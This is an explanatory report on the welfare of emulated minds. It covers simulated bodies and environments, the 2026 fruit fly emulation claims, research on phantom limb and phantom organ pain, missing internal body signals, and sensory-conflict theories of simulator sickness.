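# Embodiment, virtual environments and subjective speed as welfare conditions for emulated minds

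## What an emulated brain must be given: a body, a world and a clock

Whole brain emulation, popularly called "uploading", is a proposed technology for copying a mind into software. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build a computer model that works the way the original did. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal. Later work still builds on the technical roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom published as *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008).

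A brain model by itself has nothing to look at or move, so whoever runs it has to supply a body for it to feel and a world for that body to act in. The operator also chooses how fast everything runs and can stop the run or return it to an earlier saved state. If the model has experiences, these settings are its living conditions and can be good or bad for it.

The term emulation comes from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom use it in the same sense for brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. Formally, suppose a system's state x changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) for an input I, and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with state X and rules F and G, simulates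 the first if the same inputs and a nearly matching starting state give the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. Brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two runs diverge, so no copy would pass this strict test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, which requires only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

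*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction between emulating a brain and imitating behaviour with the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing. Similarly, a program that copies only behaviour could complain of toothache in the diarist's exact words without containing anything like the state that caused the diarist to complain.

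### One turn of the loop

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the software into a brain emulator, a body simulation and an environment simulation, which pass signals in a loop. Suppose an emulated woman reaches for a mug. Her emulated motor neurons fire, and the brain emulator sends their signals to the body simulation, which converts them into muscle contractions. The simplest muscle models are springs whose tension rises in proportion to the neural signal. Better models fit recorded data on how a real muscle's force depends on its stimulation, length and velocity. The muscles pull on a jointed skeleton, and the arm moves.

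The environment simulation then works out what the hand has touched. Its core is a physics engine, of the kind used in video games, that computes the collision between fingers and mug and the resulting forces. Other routines compute the light and sound that reach her. A programmer has set the mug's temperature.

Simulated receptors turn all this back into nerve impulses. Those in the skin respond to pressure, vibration and heat, and pain receptors fire if the force or heat is excessive. Stretch receptors in the muscles and tendons take their values from the body simulation, so she knows where her arm is without looking. These impulses are the afferent signals, which travel from body to brain. They enter the brain emulator and change its state, which shapes the next motor signals. She tightens her grip, or lets go because the mug is too hot. Convincing touch may need thousands of updates a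 second. All three programs must also keep the same time, whatever speed factor (seconds of brain activity per second on the clock) the operator chooses.

A body also supplies its brain with nutrients, hormones, salts, dissolved gases and possibly immune signals. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the relevant chemistry involves some 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or more slowly, and they expect it to be fairly simple to model compared with the brain. An emulation would therefore feel hunger only if someone chose to include it. They write that the ability to feel pain from simulated inflammation "may be unnecessary verisimilitude".

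The spinal cord is more troublesome because it holds learned circuits for standing and stepping, which a scan of the brain alone would miss. A generic cord might adapt to the emulated brain, but perhaps only over months of the emulation's own time, during which its body would be "essentially paralysed". Sandberg and Bostrom count this as a limit on the emulation's usefulness, but a conscious emulation would also experience the paralysis.

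A robot in the real world could replace the simulated body and world. The loop would be the same, except that the body software would only translate between nerve signals and the robot's hardware.

### Adequate and convincing

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish two grades of simulated body and environment, adequate and convincing. An adequate body simulation gives the emulation enough information, of the right kind, to function and act. A convincing one feels nearly or wholly indistinguishable from the original body. An adequate environment provides enough input to activate the emulation and let it interact, so that its state and function "can be evaluated". A convincing environment would be hard or impossible for the emulated being to tell from reality.

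An environment is adequate if it gives an experimenter what they need to test the model. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that game engines and virtual worlds such as Second Life were already nearly adequate, although these offered only sight and sound. Convincingness depends instead on what the emulation can notice, so it does not require perfect physics. People who are not paying close attention accept 20 per cent changes in an object's length, and even attentive people miss changes of about 3 per cent.

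They mention welfare only once in their account of environments. They write that an emulation may need a convincing environment "only if" someone cares about the long-term mental well-being of emulated people or other mammals. They think a human could possibly adapt to a merely adequate world but would probably find it confining or short of stimulation. They cite no study for this, though elsewhere they point to experiments in which sensory or motor deprivation impaired people's thinking and perception within days. The "only if" condition is also broader than it seems, because mental well-being is always at stake once emulations are conscious and run for long periods.

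The computing power required would not justify giving an emulated brain a poor world. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion calculations a second, and a detailed muscular body about a hundred trillion. They estimate that a human brain modelled as a network of spiking neurons would take a million trillion, so the body and world together would add about a thousandth or less to the total. Lack of knowledge may be a greater obstacle than lack of computing power, since in 2008 they could find no work on smell and taste in virtual reality.

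Neither grade measures how pleasant a life is, because an emulation could have a convincing body with the original's painful arthritis, or live in a convincing world where it is imprisoned.

### Whether a faithful emulation needs a body at all

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the dispute over embodiment, which they define as connecting the emulated brain's inputs and outputs to a virtual or physical environment. Supporters argue that deprivation does damage and that brain function may not stay stable without continuous interaction. Some would go further and copy the person's original body. People tune their motor skills to their own limb lengths, mass and muscles, partly in the spinal cord, so a different body might spoil abilities that took years to acquire. Hormones and metabolites also constantly modulate the brain, and a person's baseline temperament and drives may depend on them.

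The opposing view is that identity lies in long-term memories and personality, which the brain stores, while hormonal states and passing moods come mostly from the rest of the body. People lose limbs and organs, or have a cochlea or retina replaced, and remain themselves. The brain lays out its sensory and motor functions in orderly maps, which gives engineers somewhere to connect new inputs and outputs. On this view, an adequate body would be enough if the emulated brain could rewire itself to fit it.

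Both sides are arguing about faithfulness, and mostly about whether the emulation would still be the same person. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* is a technical survey, and its preface excludes ethics and consciousness. That omission matters when reading the case against embodiment. A man who loses a leg is still himself, but he may be in constant pain. The argument sets aside moods and hormonal states as transient, yet they are a large part of what makes a day worth having. Even if the brain carries identity, that doesn't settle what sort of body an emulation needs to live well.

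### The fly models of 2026

The closest thing to a working example is a fruit fly. On 8 March 2026, Michael Andregg of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that his team had uploaded one. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) says the model combined a published connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which) with a simple neuron model and a simulated body. He reports that it reached 91 per cent "behavior accuracy", a figure the announcement does not explain.

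Two days later Eon Systems described the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, and the body has 87 joints. When the virtual fly's legs touch sugar, the software activates taste neurons in the brain model. Activity spreads through the network to a few descending neurons, which in a living fly carry commands from the brain towards the body. The software translates their activity into instructions to turn, walk, groom or feed, and passes these to movement controllers that the developers had trained separately to imitate real flies. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon concedes may be too slow for some behaviours.

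The loop is complete in outline but much simplified. A fly has over a thousand descending neurons, and the model uses a handful. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each signal should affect the body. The visual input hardly influences what the fly does, and the company itself calls it somewhat "decorative". Hunger, hormones, learning and most other internal states are missing. On the scale that Zanichelli and colleagues use to separate simulations from emulations, Eon's fly is at the "pure simulation" end for plasticity because the connections in its network never change.

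Outside researchers doubted Eon's claim to have uploaded a fly, and *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* describes some of them accusing the company of misrepresentation. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that, at the time of the announcement, Eon had published code for the brain model, which was based on work from 2024, but not for the new link between brain and body. In response to the claim, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of a nematode worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained the combination. The Transmitter reports that the worm network could drive the fly body. Lifelike movement is therefore poor evidence that a fly's wiring is producing it, and even weaker evidence of what an emulated fly feels.

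Andregg has nonetheless called his fly conscious in a limited way, able to smell and taste, according to Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). He was more careful in his announcement, saying that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working on "a rich environment, not just a test box". This is an early case of a developer treating the environment as something owed to the emulation. It is hard to see how a richer world could benefit this fly, which has no appetite to satisfy and, as Andregg says, cannot form long-term memories.

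On 3 September 2026, Google Research and its partners released a map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with some 166,000 neurons, and the experiments spread to hobbyists. *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) describes hundreds of demonstrations within weeks, including flies that seemed to play Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Al Bayan's *ذبابة أسيرة الإنترنت.. تلعب وتُعاقب ثم تذهب إلى العمل* describes a crude form of punishment in a version for the shooting game Doom. Whenever the character took a hit, the program signalled two dopamine-linked neurons and then sent the fly back into the game. The same article remarks that people given a digital copy of a small nervous system sent it into battle instead of putting it in a virtual garden. Webb thought the connectome was unlikely to be sentient but still felt uneasy.

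In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026), who writes about neuroscience and AI, responds to such worries by saying that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had overlearned a single track and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behavior. The connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of each cell. The 2024 brain model behind Eon's fly gave every neuron identical properties and scaled all the connections by one constant, which its makers found by trial and error.

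These are strong reasons to deny that the flies are emulations. They bear less directly on consciousness, because someone could accept that these parameters are missing and still think that a rough copy of the wiring is enough for some faint experience. Still, if so much of the original's causal structure is missing, that real flies may feel something gives little reason to think that these models do.

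### Consciousness, Sandberg's rule and three accounts of welfare

Whether any computer model could be conscious is a separate, unsettled question. From here on, this report assumes that a faithful emulation of a conscious brain is conscious, because otherwise it could not feel comfort or discomfort. The assumption does not cover the simulated flies of 2026 or programs that only copy behaviour.

People who reject or doubt the assumption can adopt a more cautious principle. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat virtual animals. As quoted by BioEdge, it says we should suppose that an emulated system could have whatever mental properties its original has, and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the protections of a laboratory mouse. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that a suffering human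 emulation is as bad as a suffering human. He added that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, whom their makers would have a duty to look after. Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* similarly holds that how a being came into existence does not affect its moral status.

The rule makes no reduction for partial copies and gives little guidance on conditions that no original has lived under. No laboratory mouse has lived at ten times normal speed or been restored to an earlier state. For those conditions, the analogy has to draw on the closest human or animal experience.

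The meaning of "going well" also matters, and philosophers commonly sort the answers into three groups. The first holds that a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to the person living it. The second holds that it goes well if the person gets what she wants, whether or not she ever finds out. The third holds that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them.

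The three accounts often agree. Unrelieved pain is bad on the first, bad on the second because most people want it to stop, and bad on the third because it crowds out nearly everything on that account's list. The accounts disagree when the world is convincing but false. An emulated man might live contentedly in a simulated village he believes is real, and write every week to his sister, not knowing that a program writes her replies. On the first account, nothing is wrong so long as he never suspects. On the second, he is badly off because he wants to be in touch with his sister and is not. On the third, he lacks a real relationship and a true picture of his own situation, and a more realistic simulation would not give him either.

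## Missing body signals, phantom sensations and phantom pain

A brain scan would copy the regions that control and sense the body, but not the body itself. Suppose a healthy man wakes as an emulation. His brain still maps two arms, two legs, a heart and a bladder, but software has to supply every signal from them. Programmers may leave some signals out because they lack time or nobody knows how to produce them, and they will probably get others wrong. The closest human evidence on how that might feel comes from people who have lost a limb.

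Most people who lose a limb still feel it. A phantom sensation is any feeling that seems to come from a missing part of the body, such as tingling, warmth or a movement of the toes. Phantom pain is pain that seems to come from the missing part, while stump pain is pain in what remains of the limb. Deafferentation is the physical loss of sensory signals from part of the body, and it does not always produce a phantom. It also occurs in limbs that are still attached, when injury cuts their nerves off from the brain. *Phantom limb pain* (Flor, Nikolajsen and Jensen, 2006) applies the term phantom pain to those limbs too.

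If the man's makers had not simulated his arms, he would receive no sensory signals from them. Whether he felt phantom arms, and whether they hurt, would depend on what causes phantom limbs, which researchers have disagreed about for decades.

### How many amputees have phantom pain

*The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain* (Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues, 2020) combines 39 datasets covering 12,738 people with amputations and estimates that 64 per cent have phantom pain (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 68). Figures from the individual studies ranged from under 30 per cent to nearly 86, far more variation than chance would explain. The few studies at low risk of bias gave almost the same average, 63 per cent, but none of the 39 used a validated measure of phantom pain. Other reviews and registries give slightly lower figures. *A systematic review of the prevalence of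 postamputation and chronic neuropathic pain* gives 57 per cent for military amputees, and in *Pain After Lower Limb Amputations*, a German registry study, 210 of 360 patients (58 per cent) reported phantom pain.

These figures count anyone who reports phantom pain, however mild or rare, so they show that it is common after limb loss but not how bad it usually is. Limakatso and colleagues also found that pain before the operation, pain in the stump and amputation higher up the limb raised the risk.

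People can feel phantom pain without a clear sense of the missing limb. *The German adaptation of the Amputee Body Image Scale* reports that, of 191 leg amputees, 53.4 per cent had been aware of a phantom in the previous three months and 53.9 per cent had felt phantom pain. Asking an emulation whether it feels any missing limbs would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it is in pain.

### Explanations that place the cause in the brain

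The psychologist Ronald Melzack proposed that a network spread across the brain, the neuromatrix, generates the experience of having a body. On his account, genes lay down the basic network and sensory signals then modify it, but it can run without those signals. A missing arm still feels present because the network that produced the feeling of an arm is still there. Pain arises when the network loses the signals that normally regulate its output. For example, it may send stronger and stronger commands to a limb that never moves, which the person feels as cramp.

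This theory can explain phantoms in people who never had the limb, but it is hard to test. It also doesn't explain by itself why about a third of amputees have no phantom pain, even though they have lost the same signals.

A more specific theory attributes phantom pain to changes in the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain's surface that holds a map of the body. The hand's area lies next to the face's. In monkeys that had lost the input from a limb, the limb's area began to respond to body parts mapped next to it. Flor, Elbert and colleagues (1995), in *Phantom-limb pain as a perceptual correlate of cortical reorganization following arm amputation*, found that the amputees with the worst phantom pain were those whose face area had moved furthest towards the area of the missing hand. According to *Brain (re)organisation following amputation*, other groups repeated the finding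 with several methods, but nobody established a similar link for painless phantom sensations. The proposed mechanism is that signals from the face enter the hand area, which processes them abnormally, and the person feels pain in the missing hand.

This correlation doesn't show which came first, since pain signals from an injured nerve might alter the map. It is also unclear why stray signals from the face should hurt when direct electrical stimulation of the primary somatosensory cortex does not.

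Tamar Makin's group concluded nearly the opposite, that phantom pain goes with a lasting map of the missing hand. In 2013 they scanned hand amputees, people with two hands and people born with one hand, in a study described in Live Science's *New Theory Explains Why Amputees Feel Phantom Pain*. Amputees with worse chronic pain showed stronger activity in the hand area when they moved the phantom. *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation* (Makin, Scholz and colleagues, 2015) did not find that phantom pain depended on remapping, and *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) found separate areas for individual missing fingers decades after amputation. *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand* later reported the same pattern of stronger hand-area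 activity in amputees with worse pain.

All these studies compared amputees with other people, so none could show what a particular amputee's map had looked like before amputation. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned the same people before and after surgery. Over seven years they recruited 18 people who were preparing for hand amputation in the UK, and three completed the study. They scanned each of the three twice before surgery and again three and six months after it. They also scanned one after a year and a half and another after five years. During the scans, participants tapped single fingers, or tried to tap single phantom fingers, and pursed their lips on cue. Sixteen people with both arms did the same over six months for comparison.

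The maps hardly changed. For each finger, the pattern of activity before surgery correlated with the pattern six months afterwards at 0.68 to 0.91, which is normal for people without amputations. The team also trained a program to tell the fingers apart using scans from before the amputation. The program was right 67 to 90 per cent of the time on the last scans after the amputation, well above chance. Lip activity did not spread into the hand's area, nor had it done so in 26 other amputees, who had lost their limbs an average of 23.5 years earlier.

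Schone and colleagues think earlier researchers saw a takeover because of how they mapped the cortex. Those researchers stimulated the remaining body parts and assigned each patch of cortex to whichever part produced the biggest response. Because the hand was missing from the comparison, its area could be assigned to the lips even if they produced only a weak response. When the amputee moves the phantom hand, the hand's own response reappears.

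The study had only three participants, and in two of them the fingers were somewhat harder to tell apart on the final scan. It also examined only the brain's maps, and a stable map doesn't explain phantom pain. But all three participants had vivid phantom sensations and could move their phantom fingers, so large-scale remapping isn't necessary for a phantom, at least in adults.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, go further and argue that injury never gives a cortical area a truly new function, even early in life. In one experiment they cite, researchers destroyed the patch of a mouse's cortex serving one whisker. No additional cells in the neighbouring patches began responding to that whisker. Some cells there had always responded to it, and these became more responsive only when the researchers plucked all the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on the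 one that remained. Makin and Krakauer think most supposed rewiring is likewise a strengthening of connections that existed before the injury.

### A source outside the brain

When a surgeon amputates a limb, most of the sensory nerve cells that served it survive. Their cell bodies sit in the dorsal root ganglia, small clusters beside the spinal cord, and can keep firing without input from the limb. Cut nerve endings in the stump form tangles called neuromas, which can also fire.

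Vaso, Adahan and colleagues (2014), in *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain*, tested whether this firing causes phantom pain by blocking it with the local anaesthetic lidocaine. They reasoned that the block should stop the pain if stray signals cause it, but should not relieve pain caused by a lack of signals, because it would block the few that remain.

Researchers treated 31 leg amputees at clinics in Albania and Israel. Eleven had an injection into the spinal canal, and all 11 lost their phantom pain, usually within ten minutes. All but one also lost their painless phantom sensations. Both the pain and the sensations usually began to return after two or three hours. Thirteen people, eight of whom had also had the spinal injection, had an injection beside one or two of the ganglia that had served the missing leg. Eleven lost the pain completely, and the other two estimated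 reductions of 60 and 90 per cent. One man had lost both legs and had pain in each phantom. An injection on the right stopped the pain only on that side, and an injection on the left a week later stopped the pain there. A drug acting on the whole body would have affected both sides.

The remaining 15 patients received lidocaine too weak to block impulses travelling up from the stump but strong enough to quiet a ganglion's own firing. Ten lost their phantom pain, four reported that it fell by 75 to 95 per cent, and one estimated that it fell by half. They could walk on their artificial legs almost at once. In a few patients, the doctors numbed leg nerves or neuromas instead, and the phantom persisted. Vaso and colleagues conclude that the ganglia are the main source of phantom pain.

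The trial had no separate placebo group, and the medical staff knew what they were injecting. Doctors first gave the Albanian ganglion group saline and sham injections, sometimes promising relief before a sham, and neither relieved the pain. The Israeli patients had no such comparison and received the lidocaine mixed with a steroid and a contrast dye in one injection. The trial therefore supports a source of the pain somewhere in the nerves more strongly than it supports the ganglia over the stump as that source. The researchers did not follow patients systematically beyond a few hours.

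*Development of Phantom Limb Pain after Femoral Nerve Block* (Siddiqui, Sifonios and colleagues, 2014) describes a 29-year-old amputee whose phantom pain began after an anaesthetic block of a nerve in his leg. Blocks at other sites have relieved phantom pain in some patients but not others, perhaps because the finest pain fibres are hard to block completely.

The evidence for a peripheral source is compatible with a preserved map. If the brain still has an area for the missing foot, a person will feel stray signals from a ganglion as coming from that foot. *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand* similarly proposes that input from damaged nerves helps keep the brain's hand area active. A commentary from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) also describes peripheral and central causes as potentially complementary. The nerve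 blocks are the best evidence about what sustains the pain from hour to hour, because they are the only experiments here that stopped it. They are weaker evidence about why stray signals cause agony in one person and a faint tingle in another.

### What the explanations predict for an emulation

If the ganglia drive phantom pain, a scan of the brain alone would not capture the cause. The man without simulated arms would feel no pain in his missing arms. He might not feel the arms at all, since the blocks usually removed painless phantom sensations too. An amputee with years of severe phantom pain might wake from the scan without it.

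This could change if engineers extended the scan below the brain to capture the spinal cord's walking circuits. The ganglia lie just outside the cord, so the scan might include them too, and a faithful copy of an amputee's ganglia would reproduce their stray firing. Even with a brain-only scan, careless programming could have a similar effect if a software fault sent random impulses along an arm's simulated pain fibres. The emulation would then have no injury to explain the signals. For limbs, wrong signals are probably more dangerous than missing ones.

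Melzack's theory suggests a worse outcome. The neuromatrix is in the brain, so the scan would copy it, and an emulation with no afferent signals could feel a whole phantom body, any part of which might hurt. The remedy would be to supply realistic signals from the start.

According to the reorganisation theory, phantom pain would develop later and depend on what else the emulation could feel. The healthy man would have none at first, because his brain's map of his body was intact when he was scanned. If the model allowed connections to change, signals from his face might then spread into the unused hand areas over weeks or months of subjective time. This couldn't happen if he received no body signals at all, so a virtual body with a detailed face and no hands could be worse in this respect than no body.

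If the brain's map of a missing limb is preserved, the phantom limb should last. Schone and colleagues suggest that signals from within the brain, such as commands to move, can maintain the map without any input from the limb. An emulation that kept trying to move its missing arms could maintain its map of them in the same way, so its makers should not expect the feeling of having arms to fade after a few years. A preserved map is not by itself a reason to expect pain.

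### Ian Waterman, and people born without a limb

Ian Waterman was a 19-year-old English butcher when an illness destroyed his sense of touch and position from the neck down. His muscles and motor nerves still worked, and he could feel pain and temperature. But he no longer knew where his limbs were unless he looked at them, and at first he could not control them. He taught himself to sit, stand and walk by watching his body and planning each movement, but he could not stay upright in the dark.

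An emulation could be in much the same state if its makers supplied sight, pain and heat but postponed the sense of position. It might pass a test of walking across a room and still find every step exhausting. The omission would be hard to excuse, because the body simulation already includes the muscle and tendon lengths that determine the position of each limb.

Waterman lost far more bodily sensation than most amputees do, but he lost only some kinds, and he still had his body and could see it. His case is therefore weak evidence about the effects of losing every signal at once.

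Some people born without a limb report phantoms, and Limakatso and colleagues cite reports of phantom pain among them, although it seems to be more common after surgery or injury. A ganglion that once served the limb is an awkward explanation for these cases, because the limb never grew and no nerves to it were cut. The inherited body plan that Melzack proposed would fit better, but brain scans don't give it much support. Technology Networks' *New Theory of Phantom Pain Could Mean End for Illusory Treatments* describes a study of 17 amputees who still had detailed maps of their missing fingers after an average of 18 years, while people born without a hand had none.

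A phantom might not need a detailed finger map, or it might depend on some other part of the brain. Either way, an emulation with an exact copy of the original's body might still feel parts that body lacks. If a woman born without a left hand felt a phantom one before her scan, her emulation might feel it too.

Nobody has lost every bodily signal and then described it. Amputees keep most of their bodies, including the skin next to the missing part, and surgery has injured their nerves, so their experience can't show whether missing a whole body would feel like many phantom limbs, one large phantom or nothing. The man with two phantom legs is slight evidence for many phantoms, because his two pains differed in strength and quality and responded to treatment separately. Healthy people who spend time with very little sensory input sometimes hallucinate, so an emulation without bodily signals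 might hallucinate too. It would also be wrong to apply the 64 per cent figure to each of an emulation's missing limbs, because the figure comes only from people who had real amputations.

### Heartbeat, breathing and hunger

For internal signals, silence may be worse than it is for a limb, because some of them have no neutral "off" setting.

Breathing is the clearest example. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide, and the brainstem contains cells that respond to its level in the blood, so a whole-brain scan would copy them. The software would then have to supply those cells with a carbon dioxide level. If it held that level too high, the emulation could feel that it was suffocating, and no amount of simulated breathing would help. Sandberg and Bostrom note that fairly simple models already reproduce blood oxygen accurately and might be enough to connect exertion to the state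 of the brain. Carbon dioxide would have to be modelled too, and the simulated lungs would have to signal when they stretch, since part of the relief of a breath comes from feeling it.

Similarly, a programmer who left the hormone leptin out of the model to spare an emulation hunger might make it hungry instead. Fat tissue releases leptin, and a very low level of it makes people hungry. People born unable to produce it are ravenous from infancy, however much they eat. Preventing hunger would require holding leptin and the other appetite signals at the levels they reach after a good meal.

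The effect of a missing heartbeat is harder to judge. Some patients live for years with almost no pulse because a heart pump pushes their blood continuously, which suggests that people can do without the beat. But their arteries still send signals about blood pressure. In an ordinary body, a sharp drop in those signals sets off the reflexes that follow heavy bleeding. Nobody knows whether an emulation that lacked the signals would feel alarm.

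Internal organs can also leave phantoms. Some people still feel their bladder as full or in spasm after its removal, according to *Dorsal Root Ganglion Stimulation for the Management of Phantom Bladder Pain*. The evidence is a few case reports, and the usual suspected cause is the severed nerves, which a brain scan would not include. But if part of the cause is in the brain, an emulation without a urinary system could feel an urgent need to urinate and have no way to relieve it.

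### Supplying signals, mirrors and virtual painkillers

An emulation has one large advantage over an amputee, because its makers can simulate the missing arm, connect its signals to the right places in the brain and check whether the emulation stops feeling a separate phantom. On every theory considered here, this should help, or at least do no harm, if the signals are right.

Removing a phantom does not always help the person who feels it. Several of Vaso and colleagues' patients found it disconcerting to walk on an artificial leg after the block removed their usual phantom, and one said it felt like walking on a wooden leg that was not his own. Another lost his pain and was left with a phantom that he called pleasant. If an emulation already feels its legs, giving it a simulated body that sends ordinary signals would be better than silencing the feeling.

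Mirror therapy tries to supply visual feedback from a missing limb when its other signals can't be restored. The amputee places the intact hand in front of a mirror so that its reflection appears where the missing hand would be, then moves both together and sees the phantom hand appear to move as intended. According to *Motor Cortex Stimulation for Pain Relief*, the rationale is that pain results from a mismatch between the intention to move and the absence of feedback, and that sight can partly correct the mismatch. When the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran introduced the method, many of his patients reported a striking reduction in pain or complete relief.

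Later results with the mirror are less impressive. Vaso and colleagues say only that it can help "at least temporarily". *Does Brain Reorganization Cause Phantom Limb Pain?*, an article in the amputee magazine *Amplitude*, says that no therapy based on the reorganisation theory has been shown to reduce phantom pain broadly. Showing an emulation a moving arm would be easy, and a similar mixture of sight and timing produces the rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is theirs. But the makers could simulate touch as well, so an arm that the emulation could see but not feel would be a poor stopgap.

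Sandberg has proposed treating persistent pain with virtual painkillers, which would act directly on the emulated nervous system. Unlike a real drug, which spreads through the body and affects whatever it reaches, a virtual painkiller could silence only chosen simulated nerve fibres, and the operator could undo it at once. It would work well against pain that enters from the body simulation. Pain that starts within the emulated brain would be harder to treat, because the operator would have to find and change the activity responsible, which might also alter the person's moods or decisions. If an emulation cannot speak, someone would also have to detect its pain from its neural activity.

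Permanent pain relief can be dangerous. People with congenital insensitivity to pain are born unable to feel it, and as children many bite their tongues and lips, burn themselves and walk on broken bones. Repeated injuries can ruin their joints. A simulated body need not suffer lasting damage, so an emulation in a virtual world could lose much of its pain without the same consequences. An emulation that controlled a robot would still need some warning that the robot's hand was in a fire. The warning could be brief and much less painful than a burn, as long as it was unpleasant enough to make the emulation pull away.

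Inflammatory pain is easier to leave out, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest an emulation may not need it. The ache after an ankle sprain discourages walking while the tissue heals. A simulated ankle has no tissue to heal, so the ache would serve no purpose, and omitting it would take less programming than including it. Leaving it out would not help someone whose years of arthritis had already changed how his brain responds to pain, because the scan would have copied those changes.

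## Conflicting senses, delayed feedback and simulator sickness

An emulation could receive every signal its original did and still feel ill if the signals disagreed or arrived late. This already happens to people in flight simulators and virtual-reality headsets. The nausea, dizziness, headache and eye strain are called simulator sickness or, in headsets, cybersickness. The condition closely resembles seasickness, and most researchers attribute both to a conflict between the sensory signals the brain receives and those it expects.

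The vestibular organs, the balance organs of the inner ear, are the most involved. Each ear has three semicircular canals, which detect turning, and two otolith organs, which detect tilt and straight-line acceleration.

### Sensory conflict

Early versions of the theory attributed sickness to conflict between the senses. Below deck, a passenger sees a still cabin while his inner ears detect the ship's rolling. The psychologist James Reason thought the brain could not compare these signals directly, because each organ has its own timing and code. In the theory he developed with J. J. Brand in the 1970s, sensory conflict is the difference between the signals the brain receives and those it predicts from the body's own movements.

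When the brain commands a movement, it uses a copy of the command to recall the sensations that followed similar past commands, and compares them with the sensations that arrive. A mismatch that lasts long enough makes the person sick. Meanwhile, the brain stores the new pairing of command and sensation, so its predictions improve and the sickness fades.

This explains why drivers seldom get carsick, although they feel the same motion as their passengers, and why running and jumping don't make people sick. It also explains why new spectacles can make people sick, since they change the visual signals the brain receives when the head turns. But Reason's account wasn't quantitative, and it didn't explain why the brain would compute a mismatch except to cause nausea.

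In *Sensory Conflict in Motion Sickness*, Oman draws on control engineering to propose that the brain keeps track of the body the way an autopilot's "observer" keeps track of an aircraft. An aircraft's sensors are noisy and do not measure everything the autopilot needs, so engineers add an observer, a program that uses a model of the aircraft to predict the sensor readings. It then uses its prediction errors to correct its estimate of the aircraft's position and speed.

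Let x be the body's true state (the position and velocity of its parts) and m the brain's motor commands. The body moves according to dx/dt = Ax + B(m + e), where e is any outside push, such as a wave. The sense organs' output is a = Sx + n, where n is noise. The brain has no direct access to x, so it keeps an estimate, x̂, and learned versions of A, B and S, written Â, B̂ and Ŝ. It predicts the sensory input Ŝx̂, and the conflict is the actual input minus the predicted input, c = a − Ŝx̂. The brain then updates its estimate by dx̂/dt = Âx̂ + B̂m + Kc, where K gives less weight to noisier senses.

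If the brain's rules are correct and nothing pushes the body, c stays close to zero. A wave makes c large because the brain did not command the motion. A headset makes c large by changing S, the rule that connects the body's movements to sensory input. The brain can reduce the conflict caused by the headset only by learning the new rule.

The second stage of Oman's model converts conflict into nausea. Conflicts are weighted by sense and added up, regardless of whether each is positive or negative. The total passes along a fast path, which responds over about a minute, and a slow path, which responds over about ten minutes and also makes the fast path more sensitive. Nausea begins when the combined output crosses a threshold, and then rises roughly with its square. A jolt that caused no nausea in the first minute can therefore cause an immediate wave of it half an hour later. A comfortable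 five-minute test would thus be poor evidence that a world is comfortable for an emulation to live in.

When Oman wrote, nobody had found a neuron that carried the conflict signal. Oman and Cullen (2014), in *Brainstem processing of vestibular sensory exafference*, describe good candidates in the brainstem and cerebellum. These neurons respond when an outside force moves the head, but during a voluntary movement the brain cancels their input by comparing it with the input it expected. This supports the first stage of the model but does not show that these neurons cause nausea.

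### Unsteady posture, and people without balance organs

Stoffregen and Riccio (1991), in *An Ecological Critique of the Sensory Conflict Theory of Motion Sickness*, argue that all versions of the theory depend on violated expectations. Researchers usually assume that the brain expects sight, balance and touch to agree, but Stoffregen and Riccio doubt that it could have acquired that expectation. Their objection is stronger against versions that simply compare signals from the eyes and inner ear than against Oman's model, in which the brain expects whatever has usually followed a given motor command, whether or not the senses agree.

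Riccio and Stoffregen argue that people get sick when they cannot keep their posture stable. Someone new to a ship, for example, has not yet learned to stand on a moving deck, and the prolonged unsteadiness makes them sick. If they are right, unsteadiness should come before nausea, and some studies have found that it does. But a sensory mismatch could still cause both, with the unsteadiness appearing first.

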